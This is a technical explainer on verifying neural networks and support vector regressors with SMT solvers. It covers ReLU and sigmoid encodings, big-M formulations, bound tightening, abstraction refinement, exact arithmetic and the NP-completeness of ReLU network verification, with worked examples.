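# Verifying neural networks and support vector regressors with SMT solvers: how the models are encoded and where the solvers run out of time

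## The models, the properties and the solver

Formal verification of a machine-learning model attempts to prove mathematically that the model's outputs stay within stated limits for every input it may receive. The idea comes from ordinary software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that avionics engineers already prove properties of individual C functions in place of some unit tests, and run an analyser over programs of a few million lines to rule out run-time errors. A trained model is also a program, and in one respect an easy one, because it is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with no loops of unpredictable length. One can therefore write the model as a logical formula and pass it to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a formula mixing logic with arithmetic has a solution.

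Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues report in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* that the first attempts at verification, around 2010, handled networks with only tens of activation functions. Procedures designed for neural networks have since handled much larger ones, but the time a proof takes still limits which models can be verified.

### Two kinds of model

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector from the layer before it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies an activation function σ to every component of the result. With L layers and input x:

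h₀ = x

hₗ = σ(Wₗ hₗ₋₁ + bₗ), for l = 1, …, L − 1

f(x) = W_L h_(L−1) + b_L

Each component of a hidden vector hₗ is one neuron. The layers are called "fully connected" because every neuron receives all the outputs of the preceding layer. Without the activation function σ, the network would reduce to a single linear map, however many layers it had. The most common activation function today is the ReLU, max(0, z), which has two straight pieces, zero for negative z and z otherwise. Older networks often use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), or the hyperbolic tangent, which are both smooth curves.

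Training starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the output error on a set of examples. Verification begins after training, when the weights are constants and the only unknown is the input x.

A support vector regressor (SVR) learns a numerical function in a different way. Smola and Schölkopf (2004), in *A tutorial on support vector regression*, describe the aim as a function that deviates from the training targets by at most ε and is otherwise as flat as possible. Errors smaller than ε cost nothing, and larger ones cost in proportion to the excess. For a linear function f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, training minimises

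½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ (ξᵢ + ξᵢ*),

where ξᵢ and ξᵢ* measure how far training point i lies beyond either edge of a tube of half-width ε around f, and C sets the price of leaving the tube. The solution, in its general form, is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b.

Here the xᵢ are training points, each αᵢ is a weight between −C and C, and k is the kernel function, which measures the similarity between a training point and the new input.

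Most of the αᵢ may be zero. Training places two constraints on each training point, one for each edge of the tube, and attaches a multiplier to each constraint; αᵢ is the difference between the two multipliers. At the optimum, the product of each multiplier and the slack in its constraint is zero. A point strictly inside the tube leaves slack on both sides, so both multipliers are zero and the point drops out of the sum. With ε = 0.1 and a training target of 2.00, a prediction of 2.05 puts the point inside the tube, where it has no influence on the formula. A prediction of 2.30 puts it outside, and its weight has size C. Points exactly on the edge can have weights in between. Smola and Schölkopf call the training points with non-zero weights support vectors. A narrow tube around noisy data leaves many points outside it, so the size of the formula depends on the data and ε as well as on the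 function being learned.

The most important kernels here are the linear kernel ⟨xᵢ, x⟩, the polynomial kernel (⟨xᵢ, x⟩ + c)^p, and the Gaussian, or RBF, kernel exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²). With a linear kernel, the sum reduces to a single weight vector w, so the number of support vectors no longer affects the work of evaluating or verifying the model. A polynomial kernel can in principle be expanded in the same way, but Smola and Schölkopf count about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ different monomials for degree 7 on images of 28 by 28 pixels. With a Gaussian kernel, each support vector keeps its own exponential term in the formula.

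### Properties and counterexamples

Nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, as Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, observes, so verification does not try to prove that a model is correct in full. It proves properties. A property consists of a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q that the outputs must then satisfy:

for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

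One of Albarghouthi's examples is a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. P describes a fast aircraft with a slow intruder at least 55,947 feet away, and Q requires the score for doing nothing to be below 1,500.

P usually admits infinitely many inputs, which rules out checking them one by one. Verification turns the statement around and searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the input condition and breaks the output condition:

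P(x) and not Q(f(x)).

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes neural network verifiers as either finding a counterexample x, an input that violates the property, or concluding that none exists. An answer of "unsatisfiable" therefore means that the property holds. "Satisfiable" means that it fails, and the solution returned with the answer is a concrete counterexample. For a model f(x) = x, with inputs within 0.1 of 1 and the requirement f(x) ≥ 1, the formula is "0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.1 and x < 1". It has the solution x = 0.99, which refutes the property. If the requirement is lowered to f(x) ≥ 0.9, the formula becomes "0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.1 and x < 0.9", which has no solution, so the property holds.

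Neural network verifiers share a file format for such queries, VNN-LIB. Its first version had no formal grammar or semantics, and solvers came to implement incompatible variants of it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies a formal grammar and semantics. It defines a query as satisfiable if some assignment of values to the inputs makes all its assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

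Studies of verification use two sorts of property so different in reach that their results do not compare directly. An output bound over the whole input domain requires that, as long as each input stays in its permitted interval, the output stays in some interval [a, b]. Leofante and colleagues trace automated verification of networks back to a property of this sort. Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one given input c:

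if ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ δ, then |f(x) − f(c)| ≤ τ.

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single component, so the inputs being checked fill a small box around c. For a classifier, the output condition is that the predicted class stays the same.

Neither property implies the other. A function can stay between 0 and 1 everywhere and still jump from one to the other between neighbouring inputs, and a function that is robust around a thousand chosen points can violate its bound elsewhere. With nine inputs that each range from 0 to 1, a box with δ = 0.1 fills only 0.2⁹ of the domain, about one part in two million. A proof of local robustness therefore guarantees far less about the whole model than a proof over the full domain, but it usually takes less solver time.

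### How an SMT solver reaches an answer

An SMT formula joins inequalities over numbers with the connectives "and", "or" and "not". Barrett and Tinelli's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* focuses mainly on the lazy approach, which uses separate solvers for the connectives and the arithmetic. A SAT solver, a program for formulas made purely of true/false variables, handles the connectives. A theory solver handles the arithmetic and receives only a list of inequalities that must all hold together.

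An example in Albarghouthi's book has three inequalities:

x ≥ 10 and (x < 0 or y ≥ 0).

The solver first replaces the inequalities with true/false variables p, q and r, which leaves the purely logical formula "p and (q or r)". The SAT solver has to set p to true, because p stands alone. If it then sets q to true, the formula is satisfied, and the theory solver receives the corresponding inequalities, x ≥ 10 and x < 0. It reports a conflict, since no number satisfies both. The SMT solver therefore adds the clause "not p or not q" to the formula. Since p must still be true, q must now be false and r must be true. The theory solver finds x = 10 and y = 0, and the SMT solver returns "satisfiable" with those values.

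When a property holds, the solver answers "unsatisfiable", as it does if x ≤ 5 replaces y ≥ 0 in the example. The first conflict is the same as before. In the second round, the solver again sets r to true, but x ≥ 10 contradicts x ≤ 5, so it adds "not p or not r". Now p must be true and q and r must both be false, but one of q and r must also be true. No assignment meets all these conditions, so the solver answers "unsatisfiable".

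For linear inequalities, the theory solver is typically a form of the simplex algorithm. It starts with every variable at zero and repairs one violated inequality at a time, adjusting the other variables as needed. For example, if the inequalities are x + y ≥ 0, −2x + y ≥ 2 and −10x + y ≥ −5, the second fails at (0, 0), so the algorithm lowers x to −1. That violates the first, so it raises y to 2/3 and x to −2/3, and all three hold. A fixed rule for choosing the next variable guarantees that the process ends, either with a solution or with an inequality that no permitted adjustment can repair.

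The new clauses save the solver a lot of work. When two inequalities conflict, one short clause rules out every combination of choices that contains both, which is about a million combinations if twenty other choices are free. When conflicts involve many inequalities, each clause rules out few combinations, and the solver can end up trying them one by one. Each ReLU adds an "or" to the formula, since its input is either positive or not, so thirty ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion.

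Solving time also depends on the kind of arithmetic. Linear inequalities without any "or" can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with their number, but allowing "or" makes the linear case NP-complete. For polynomial inequalities, Albarghouthi writes, the best known algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case, and no algorithm can decide every formula once transcendental functions in general (exponentials, logarithms, cosines) are allowed. The two models are therefore hard for different parts of the solver. A ReLU network is linear arithmetic with very many case distinctions, whereas a Gaussian SVR has none except those the property adds, so nearly all the difficulty is in the theory solver, which has to handle a sum of exponentials.

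### What an answer is worth

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. But experimenters stop each run after a time limit, often minutes or hours, and a run that reaches the limit is called a timeout. A timeout gives no evidence for or against the property, even when the verifier is complete.

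Many methods gain speed by solving a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every real behaviour of the model and some unreal ones. For the sigmoid, one can require only that inputs between 0 and 1 give outputs between 0.5 and 0.73. If no counterexample exists under these looser constraints, none exists for the true sigmoid, so the proof is valid. If a counterexample does appear, it may rely on an output that the true sigmoid never produces at that input. Urban and Miné call it a false alarm when a tool reports a correct program as incorrect. A method that uses only one fixed relaxation is therefore sound but incomplete. Finer intervals make false alarms rarer but give the solver more cases to check.

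A solver's result is also sound only for the arithmetic used in the formula. Many solvers treat a network as a function over the real numbers, but the deployed program rounds every result to finite precision. Roy and colleagues allow real-valued queries in their standard only where whoever writes the query explicitly accepts this difference.

The obvious alternative to verification is to run the model on many inputs and check the outputs. Testing takes little compute, and a single failure refutes a property, but passing tests cannot rule out failures at untried inputs. If the failing inputs fill one billionth of the domain, a million random tests will all pass with a probability of about 99.9 per cent. A regular grid with ten values for each of nine inputs already requires a billion runs, and it leaves the space between the grid points unexamined. Neural networks are known to fail in small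 regions. Leofante and colleagues date the renewed interest in verification to the discovery, in 2014 and 2015, that minimal changes to correctly classified inputs can make even state-of-the-art networks respond wrongly. A network can therefore score well on a test set and still fail right beside one of the test points.

Whether a solver can provide a proof depends on what uses up its time. The number of neurons is a likely cause, because each ReLU may double the number of cases. Extra layers also make it harder to work out a late neuron's input range from the input condition. The size of the input region matters because a ReLU needs no "or" if its input keeps the same sign throughout the region, and fewer ReLUs meet this condition as the region grows. In an SVR with a non-linear kernel, the relevant quantity is the number of support vectors. Measurements are needed to show how much each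 of these quantities adds to the solving time, and what would move the limit: better general-purpose solvers, procedures designed for one kind of model, or models trained to be easy to verify.

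## How a trained perceptron becomes a formula

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to translate and solve by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, and it computes

z₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.2. Each hidden neuron can reach 1, h₁ at the input (1, 0) and h₂ at (1, 1), so adding the two maxima proves only that y ≤ 2. A proof of the tighter bound has to show that the two neurons cannot both be close to 1 at the same input.

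### The formula and its four cases

SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, puts each operator before its arguments, so `(+ h1 h2)` means h₁ + h₂. The expression `(ite c a b)` means "if c then a, else b". The whole problem takes fourteen lines:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (> z 0.0) z 0.0))
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)
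(declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x2) (<= x2 1.0)))
(assert (= h1 (relu (- x1 x2))))
(assert (= h2 (relu (- (+ x1 x2) 1.0))))
(assert (= y (+ h1 h2)))
(assert (> y 1.2))
(check-sat)
```

The first line selects linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The last assertion negates the property, so the answer "unsat" proves that it holds.

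A ReLU is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. Once both neurons have a fixed state, only linear inequalities remain:

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs in this case | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | 1, at x₁ = 1 with any x₂ |
| on | off | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1, at (1, 0) |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1, at (1, 1) |
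| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds with 0.2 to spare. An SMT solver can prove this without computing the maximum. It searches for a solution with y > 1.2 and finds a contradiction in every case. With both neurons on, x₁ would have to exceed 1.1; with only h₁ on, x₁ − x₂ would have to exceed 1.2; with only h₂ on, x₁ + x₂ would have to exceed 2.2; and with both off, 0 would have to exceed 1.2. If the property were y ≤ 0.9 instead, the solver could stop at the first case, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 as a counterexample.

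Each of these four contradictions depends on the state of both neurons, so each clause the solver learns rules out a single combination. Adding the bounds h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≤ 1 to the formula lets the solver rule out two combinations at once. With h₁ off, y equals h₂, which is at most 1, so the solver reaches a contradiction before choosing a state for h₂ and learns that h₁ must be on. It learns in the same way that h₂ must be on, which leaves one case to refute. The bounds save only one case out of four here, but they save far more in a network with many ReLUs.

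### Named neurons and nested expressions

The translation in Albarghouthi's book gives each neuron a formula and each connection an equation, so the full formula grows in proportion to the network's size. The text above is built the same way, except that it includes the connections in the neurons' equations. An encoder could also drop h₁ and h₂ and write y as one nested expression in x₁ and x₂.

Nesting does no harm with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, each neuron's expression contains the full expressions of all neurons in the layer before, and an if-then-else contains them twice, once in the condition and once in the result. With four hidden layers of ten neurons each, the output would contain 80,000 copies of first-layer expressions, whereas naming each neuron takes only 40 variables. Local definitions in SMT-LIB avoid the copying, and solvers usually store a repeated expression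 only once, so the difference in memory can be small. Naming neurons still helps the search, because the encoder can attach bounds such as h₁ ≤ 1 to the variables. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives each ReLU two variables, one for the weighted sum that enters it and one for its output. During the search, its solver temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU, then adjusts one variable to match the other.

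### Three encodings of a ReLU

When a solver reads the if-then-else form, the condition z > 0 becomes a true/false variable, and setting that variable decides which equation holds for h. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) writes the two states out as a disjunction instead:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

Both forms have the same solutions, and both leave h unconstrained until the solver has chosen a case. An encoder can restrict h earlier by adding h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, which hold in both cases. If the property were y ≥ 0, a solver with the plain disjunctions would have to refute y < 0 in four cases, but with h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0 it could do so immediately. Without such bounds, n ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ subproblems. Katz and colleagues report that solvers come close to this worst case in practice, which limits the plain disjunctive encoding to very small networks.

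The "big-M" form removes the "or" altogether and uses a variable a that must be 0 or 1. It requires numbers l and u, with l negative and u positive, such that z always lies between them. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use these four inequalities:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z, and the third becomes h ≤ u, which has no effect. With a = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the last has no effect because z − l is never negative. The bounds l and u have to be correct. If an encoder set u = 0.5 for h₁, the formula would exclude every input at which h₁ exceeds 0.5, and an answer of "unsat" would not rule out a counterexample among those inputs.

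This form suits mixed-integer programming solvers, which optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Such a solver first solves an easier problem in which every a can take any value between 0 and 1, then fixes the variables one at a time. For the two-neuron network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, and the easier problem has a maximum of 1.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 with both a's at 0.75. Because this is above 1.2, the solver has to branch. Setting a₁ = 0 lowers the maximum to 1, which finishes that branch, but setting a₁ = 1 leaves it at 1.5, so the solver must also fix a₂. The whole proof requires solving five linear problems.

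The name comes from a shortcut in which the encoder sets l = −M and u = M for every neuron, using one large constant M, instead of computing the bounds. With M = 10, the maximum of the first problem rises to 10.5, neither choice of a₁ brings it below 1.2, and the proof takes seven linear problems. The effect is far greater in larger networks. Tjeng and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs and replaced each neuron's l and u with −M and M, where M was only the larger of |l| and |u|. The mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds, most of which went into computing the bounds.

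Even with the best l and u, the relaxed form of big-M is looser than it needs to be. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes big-M as compact, with one 0/1 variable and a fixed number of inequalities per neuron, but notes that it is generally not the tightest linear description of a neuron with several inputs. In the worked example, for instance, the inequalities h₁ ≤ 1 − x₂ and h₂ ≤ x₂ hold for every permitted input, but big-M does not imply them once a can be a fraction. Adding them gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without branching.

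Albarghouthi says that linear SMT formulas and mixed-integer programs can express the same problems, and that mixed-integer solvers may sometimes be faster. He prefers SMT because it can combine theories in one formula, for instance to verify a network together with the code that parses its input text, or to model machine numbers bit by bit.

### Neurons that are always on or always off

The input condition alone often determines whether a neuron is on or off. Suppose the property covers only inputs with x₁ between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The smallest possible z₁ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the smallest possible z₂ is 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1. Both neurons are therefore on throughout this region, so the encoder can write h₁ = z₁ and h₂ = z₂, which gives y = 2x₁ − 1. The formula contains no "or", and the solver has only one linear problem to solve. Each neuron whose state the encoder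 fixes in this way halves the number of combinations.

The calculation is interval arithmetic. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it takes the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative weight, and it does the opposite for the upper bound. This is fast, but it ignores that the neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs. Suppose the two-neuron network had a further neuron, ReLU(y − 1.2). That neuron is always off, because y never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives only y ≤ 2 and the relaxed big-M form gives y ≤ 1.5, so neither bound proves that the neuron is off. The errors accumulate with depth. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes interval bounds as very weak for deep networks in particular, while the tightest possible bounds require solving a mixed-integer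 program for each neuron, which itself takes a lot of computation.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore use interval arithmetic first, then solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. This cut their mean time per image to 3.5 seconds, from 7.8 when they solved linear programs from the start.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, includes the negated property among the constraints when he tightens the bounds, because only inputs that might break the property matter. He also repeats the process, since better bounds give a better relaxation, which gives better bounds again. On the two-neuron network, this is enough for a complete proof:

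1. With z₁ and z₂ both between −1 and 1, the relaxation allows y to be at most x₁ + 0.5. A violation therefore needs x₁ > 0.7, which raises both lower bounds to −0.3.
2. With these bounds, y is at most (2x₁ − 0.4)/1.3. A violation now needs x₁ > 0.98, and both lower bounds rise to −0.02.
3. The relaxation then allows y to be at most about 1.02, so no violation is possible.

The solver has not split any cases. Larger networks rarely avoid splitting entirely, but many of their neurons need no split. One of the digit classifiers in Tjeng and colleagues' study had 48,064 ReLUs, and when each pixel could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 312 of them on average remained open. Two other networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained by different methods. One had 121 open ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136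 seconds. The total number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

These counts depend on the input region being small. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds over all possible images instead of the box around one image, the mean time for the first of these two networks rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. A solver checking a property over the whole input domain can't restrict the bounds to a small box.

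Neurons can also stop needing a case split during the search, because each choice the solver makes tightens the bounds on other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. In a network with 300 ReLUs, that means about 30 choices along one path of the search.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent have no straight pieces, and SMT-LIB has no built-in operator for either. An encoder can write the sigmoid using the exponential function, as `(/ 1.0 (+ 1.0 (exp (- z))))`, but only some solvers, including cvc5 and MathSAT, accept `exp`. The resulting formula has no case distinctions for its activation functions, but the theory solver has to reason about exponentials, and no known algorithm can decide every such formula.

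*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* avoids the problem by using the "hard" tanh, which equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. Each neuron then has three linear cases. But hard tanh is a different function, so a proof about a network that uses it does not apply to a network that uses the smooth tanh.

Boxes give valid proofs for the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid always increases, an input between c and d must give an output between σ(c) and σ(d). An encoder can therefore divide the input axis into intervals and allow any output within the box above each interval. Albarghouthi describes the same construction for any function that only rises or only falls.

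Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, control all the boxes with a single number, the step width p. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so over any distance p it rises by at most p/4:

0 ≤ σ(z + p) − σ(z) ≤ p/4.

If z lies in the step that begins at kp, where k is an integer, the abstract neuron may output anything from σ(kp) to σ(kp) + p/4. At each end of the curve, where the sigmoid is below p/4 or above 1 − p/4, one box covers the rest. For tanh, whose steepest slope is 1, the same construction would need boxes of height p.

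The abstract network is a relaxation of the real one, so a proof about it also holds for the real one. Every true input-output pair lies inside one of the boxes. The output layer only multiplies by constants and adds, so interval arithmetic keeps every true result inside the computed interval.

Suppose the two-neuron network had sigmoids instead of ReLUs, and the property were y ≤ 1.3. The true maximum is 2σ(0.5), about 1.245, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. With p = 0.5, each abstract neuron may output up to σ(0.5) + 0.125 at that point, about 0.747, so y may reach 1.495. The solver returns the point as a counterexample, but the real network outputs 1.245 there, so the counterexample is spurious. With p = 0.1, each neuron can overshoot by at most 0.025, so the abstract output stays below 1.295 and the solver proves the property.

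### The refinement loop

Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NeVer, automates this search for a sufficiently small p:

1. It builds the abstract network with the current p and passes it to HySAT, a solver for logical combinations of arithmetic constraints.
2. If HySAT finds no violation, the property holds and the loop ends.
3. If HySAT finds one, it returns a small interval for each input. NeVer runs the real network on the midpoints of these intervals.
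4. If the real output also breaks the property, the counterexample is genuine and the loop ends. Otherwise, NeVer divides p by a fixed factor and starts again.

The test case was a network with three hidden neurons that predicted one coordinate of an industrial robot's hand from six joint angles. All its training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. NeVer started with p = 0.5 and divided it by 1.1 after each round. It proved in one round that the prediction always stays within 0.6 metres. Proving a limit of 0.575 metres took eleven rounds, by which point p had shrunk to about 0.19. For 0.55 metres, NeVer found a genuine counterexample in the twelfth round.

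The loop needs more rounds when the limit is close to the true maximum, because the boxes may overshoot that maximum by up to p/4 times the combined size of the output weights. A proof is certain only once this overshoot is smaller than the distance between the true maximum and the limit. If the limit equals the true maximum, every counterexample can be spurious and the loop may never end. The loop is also wasteful, since a spurious counterexample at one input narrows the boxes of every neuron along the whole curve. Pulina and Tacchella therefore describe their refinement as triggered by the counterexample but not guided by it.

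Narrower boxes make more work for the solver because each neuron needs more of them. The definition gives roughly (2/p)·ln(4/p) boxes per neuron, which grows slightly faster than 1/p as p shrinks. Each neuron can be in any of its boxes, so n neurons with K boxes each have up to Kⁿ combinations. The first three columns of the table follow from this arithmetic, and the others give Pulina and Tacchella's measurements for a limit of 0.65 metres.

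| Step width p | Boxes per neuron | Combinations for three neurons | Variables in HySAT | Clauses in HySAT | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 178 | 5.6 million | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | 2,676 | 19 billion | 50,774 | 443,400 | 27 hours |

All three runs proved the same property, so the extra precision didn't help here, and it makes sense to start with wide boxes. The number of neurons matters even more than the box width. A solver rules out most combinations without trying them individually, but it starts with 1,024 for ten ReLUs and ten billion for ten sigmoids with the widest boxes in the table.

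### Exact fractions

SMT solvers typically calculate with exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot turn a false property into a proved one. Trained weights can be converted to this form exactly, because computers store them as fractions. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines a *fixed-point* number as a whole number n divided by 2^f, where f is the number of binary places. Floating-point numbers are also whole numbers multiplied or divided by a power of two. For example, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is 13,421,773/134,217,728. In SMT-LIB, `0.1` means exactly one tenth, so an encoder that prints weights as short decimals gives the solver a slightly different network.

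The solver never needs irrational numbers for a piecewise-linear network. Albarghouthi points out that if a linear formula with fractional constants has a solution, it also has one in which every variable is a fraction. The simplex algorithm finds such a solution because it only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides.

Exact arithmetic is slow because the fractions get long. Multiplying two numbers with eight decimal places can give a number with sixteen, and a value that has passed through five layers of such weights can have forty. Simplex also divides, which produces denominators that no longer cancel neatly. Katz and colleagues put exact arithmetic at ten or more times slower than floating-point arithmetic, and a large network can require millions of simplex steps.

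They therefore used floating-point numbers in their solver. After every 5,000 steps, it measured the accumulated rounding error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Ehlers also used floating-point numbers, with a safety margin of 0.0001 in comparisons, and saw no differences from the results of the exact solver Yices on his test problems. Rounding is a particular problem for big-M encodings with a large M. If a solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero and M is 10,000, a neuron that should be off can output 0.1.

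A solver can also search with fast arithmetic and check only the result exactly. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes that the solver export a certificate for each case it rules out, and that a separate program check the certificate with fractions. For linear inequalities, such a certificate can be a list of multipliers that combine the inequalities into an obvious contradiction. In the two-neuron network with both neurons on, the solver has to show that 2x₁ − 1 > 1.2 and x₁ ≤ 1 cannot both hold. Multiplying the second inequality by 2 and subtracting 1 gives 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1, which contradicts the first inequality. The check takes a few multiplications and a comparison, however long the solver took to find the multipliers.

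## What complexity theory proves about the cost

A formula with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states, although a solver often rules out most of them without trying them. However, nobody has found an algorithm that can verify every ReLU network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, and there are strong reasons to think that none exists.

### NP-completeness and its proof

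A yes/no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. In verification, "yes" means a counterexample exists. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

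Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete when the input and output conditions are lists of linear inequalities. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

The first half of the NP-completeness proof has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself as the certificate, since a program can run the network on it and check the output. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, so the proof also has to show that if a counterexample exists, a short one does too. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off state of each ReLU as the certificate. Once the states are fixed, only linear inequalities remain, which a program can solve in polynomial time. If these inequalities have a solution, they also have one made of short fractions,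 which is the short counterexample that Katz and colleagues' proof needs.

This certificate can only show that a property fails. Nobody knows an equally short certificate for every property that holds, and a proof may have to refute each combination of states separately.

The second half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as everything else in NP. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete: given clauses of three true/false variables or their negations, decide whether some assignment satisfies them all. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

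(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

They translate the formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network consists of small parts called gadgets:

not(x) = 1 − x

or(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z).

The "or" gadget outputs 0 if all three of its inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The three clause outputs sum to 3 exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the sum can reach 3 would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

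But the inputs are real numbers, and setting them all to 1/2 makes every "or" gadget output 1, whatever the formula. The network needs a further gadget that forces each input to be 0 or 1. For a small constant ε, Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, so the gadget excludes nothing. Their replacement is

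bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

They then compress the construction into a single hidden layer with one output:

y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − the sum of the three terms in clause j).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m of them. With all inputs between 0 and 1, y reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The example needs 11 ReLUs and has a target of y = 2. The input (1, 1, 0, 1) gives y = 2, (0, 0, 0, 0) violates the first clause and gives y = 1, and setting all inputs to 1/2 gives y = 0.

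Shallow networks are therefore no easier in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem also stays NP-hard when every weight and constant is zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number, though this result uses networks with more layers.

### How many activation patterns an input region contains

An algorithm can always verify a network with n ReLUs by trying every combination of ReLU states and solving one linear problem for each, so its running time is at most 2ⁿ times a polynomial. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem therefore becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs never exceeds some constant. With ten ReLUs, for example, there are at most 1,024 linear problems, however many inputs the network has. If the running time doubles with each added ReLU, a solver that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more ReLUs in the same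 time.

Many combinations of ReLU states never occur. An input point's activation pattern is the combination of states it produces across all the ReLUs. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches state where its weighted sum is zero, which is a point if there is one input variable, a line if there are two and a plane if there are three. With one variable, 30 neurons have at most 30 switching points, which divide the axis into at most 31 intervals with one pattern each. In general, n neurons in one layer with d input variables give at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) patterns, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n.

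| Inputs | Most patterns for 30 ReLUs in one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 466 |
| 5 | 174,437 |
| 9 | about 23 million |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion, which is 2³⁰ |

Only patterns that occur inside the property's input region matter. The two-neuron network from the previous section has four patterns over its full domain but only one in the small box where both neurons are always on.

Adding layers multiplies the number of patterns, because the neurons of the second layer divide each region of the first again. For example, two ReLUs can compute 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding the result into another copy of the same layer doubles the number of straight pieces. Twenty copies in sequence contain only 40 ReLUs but produce about a million pieces from a single input.

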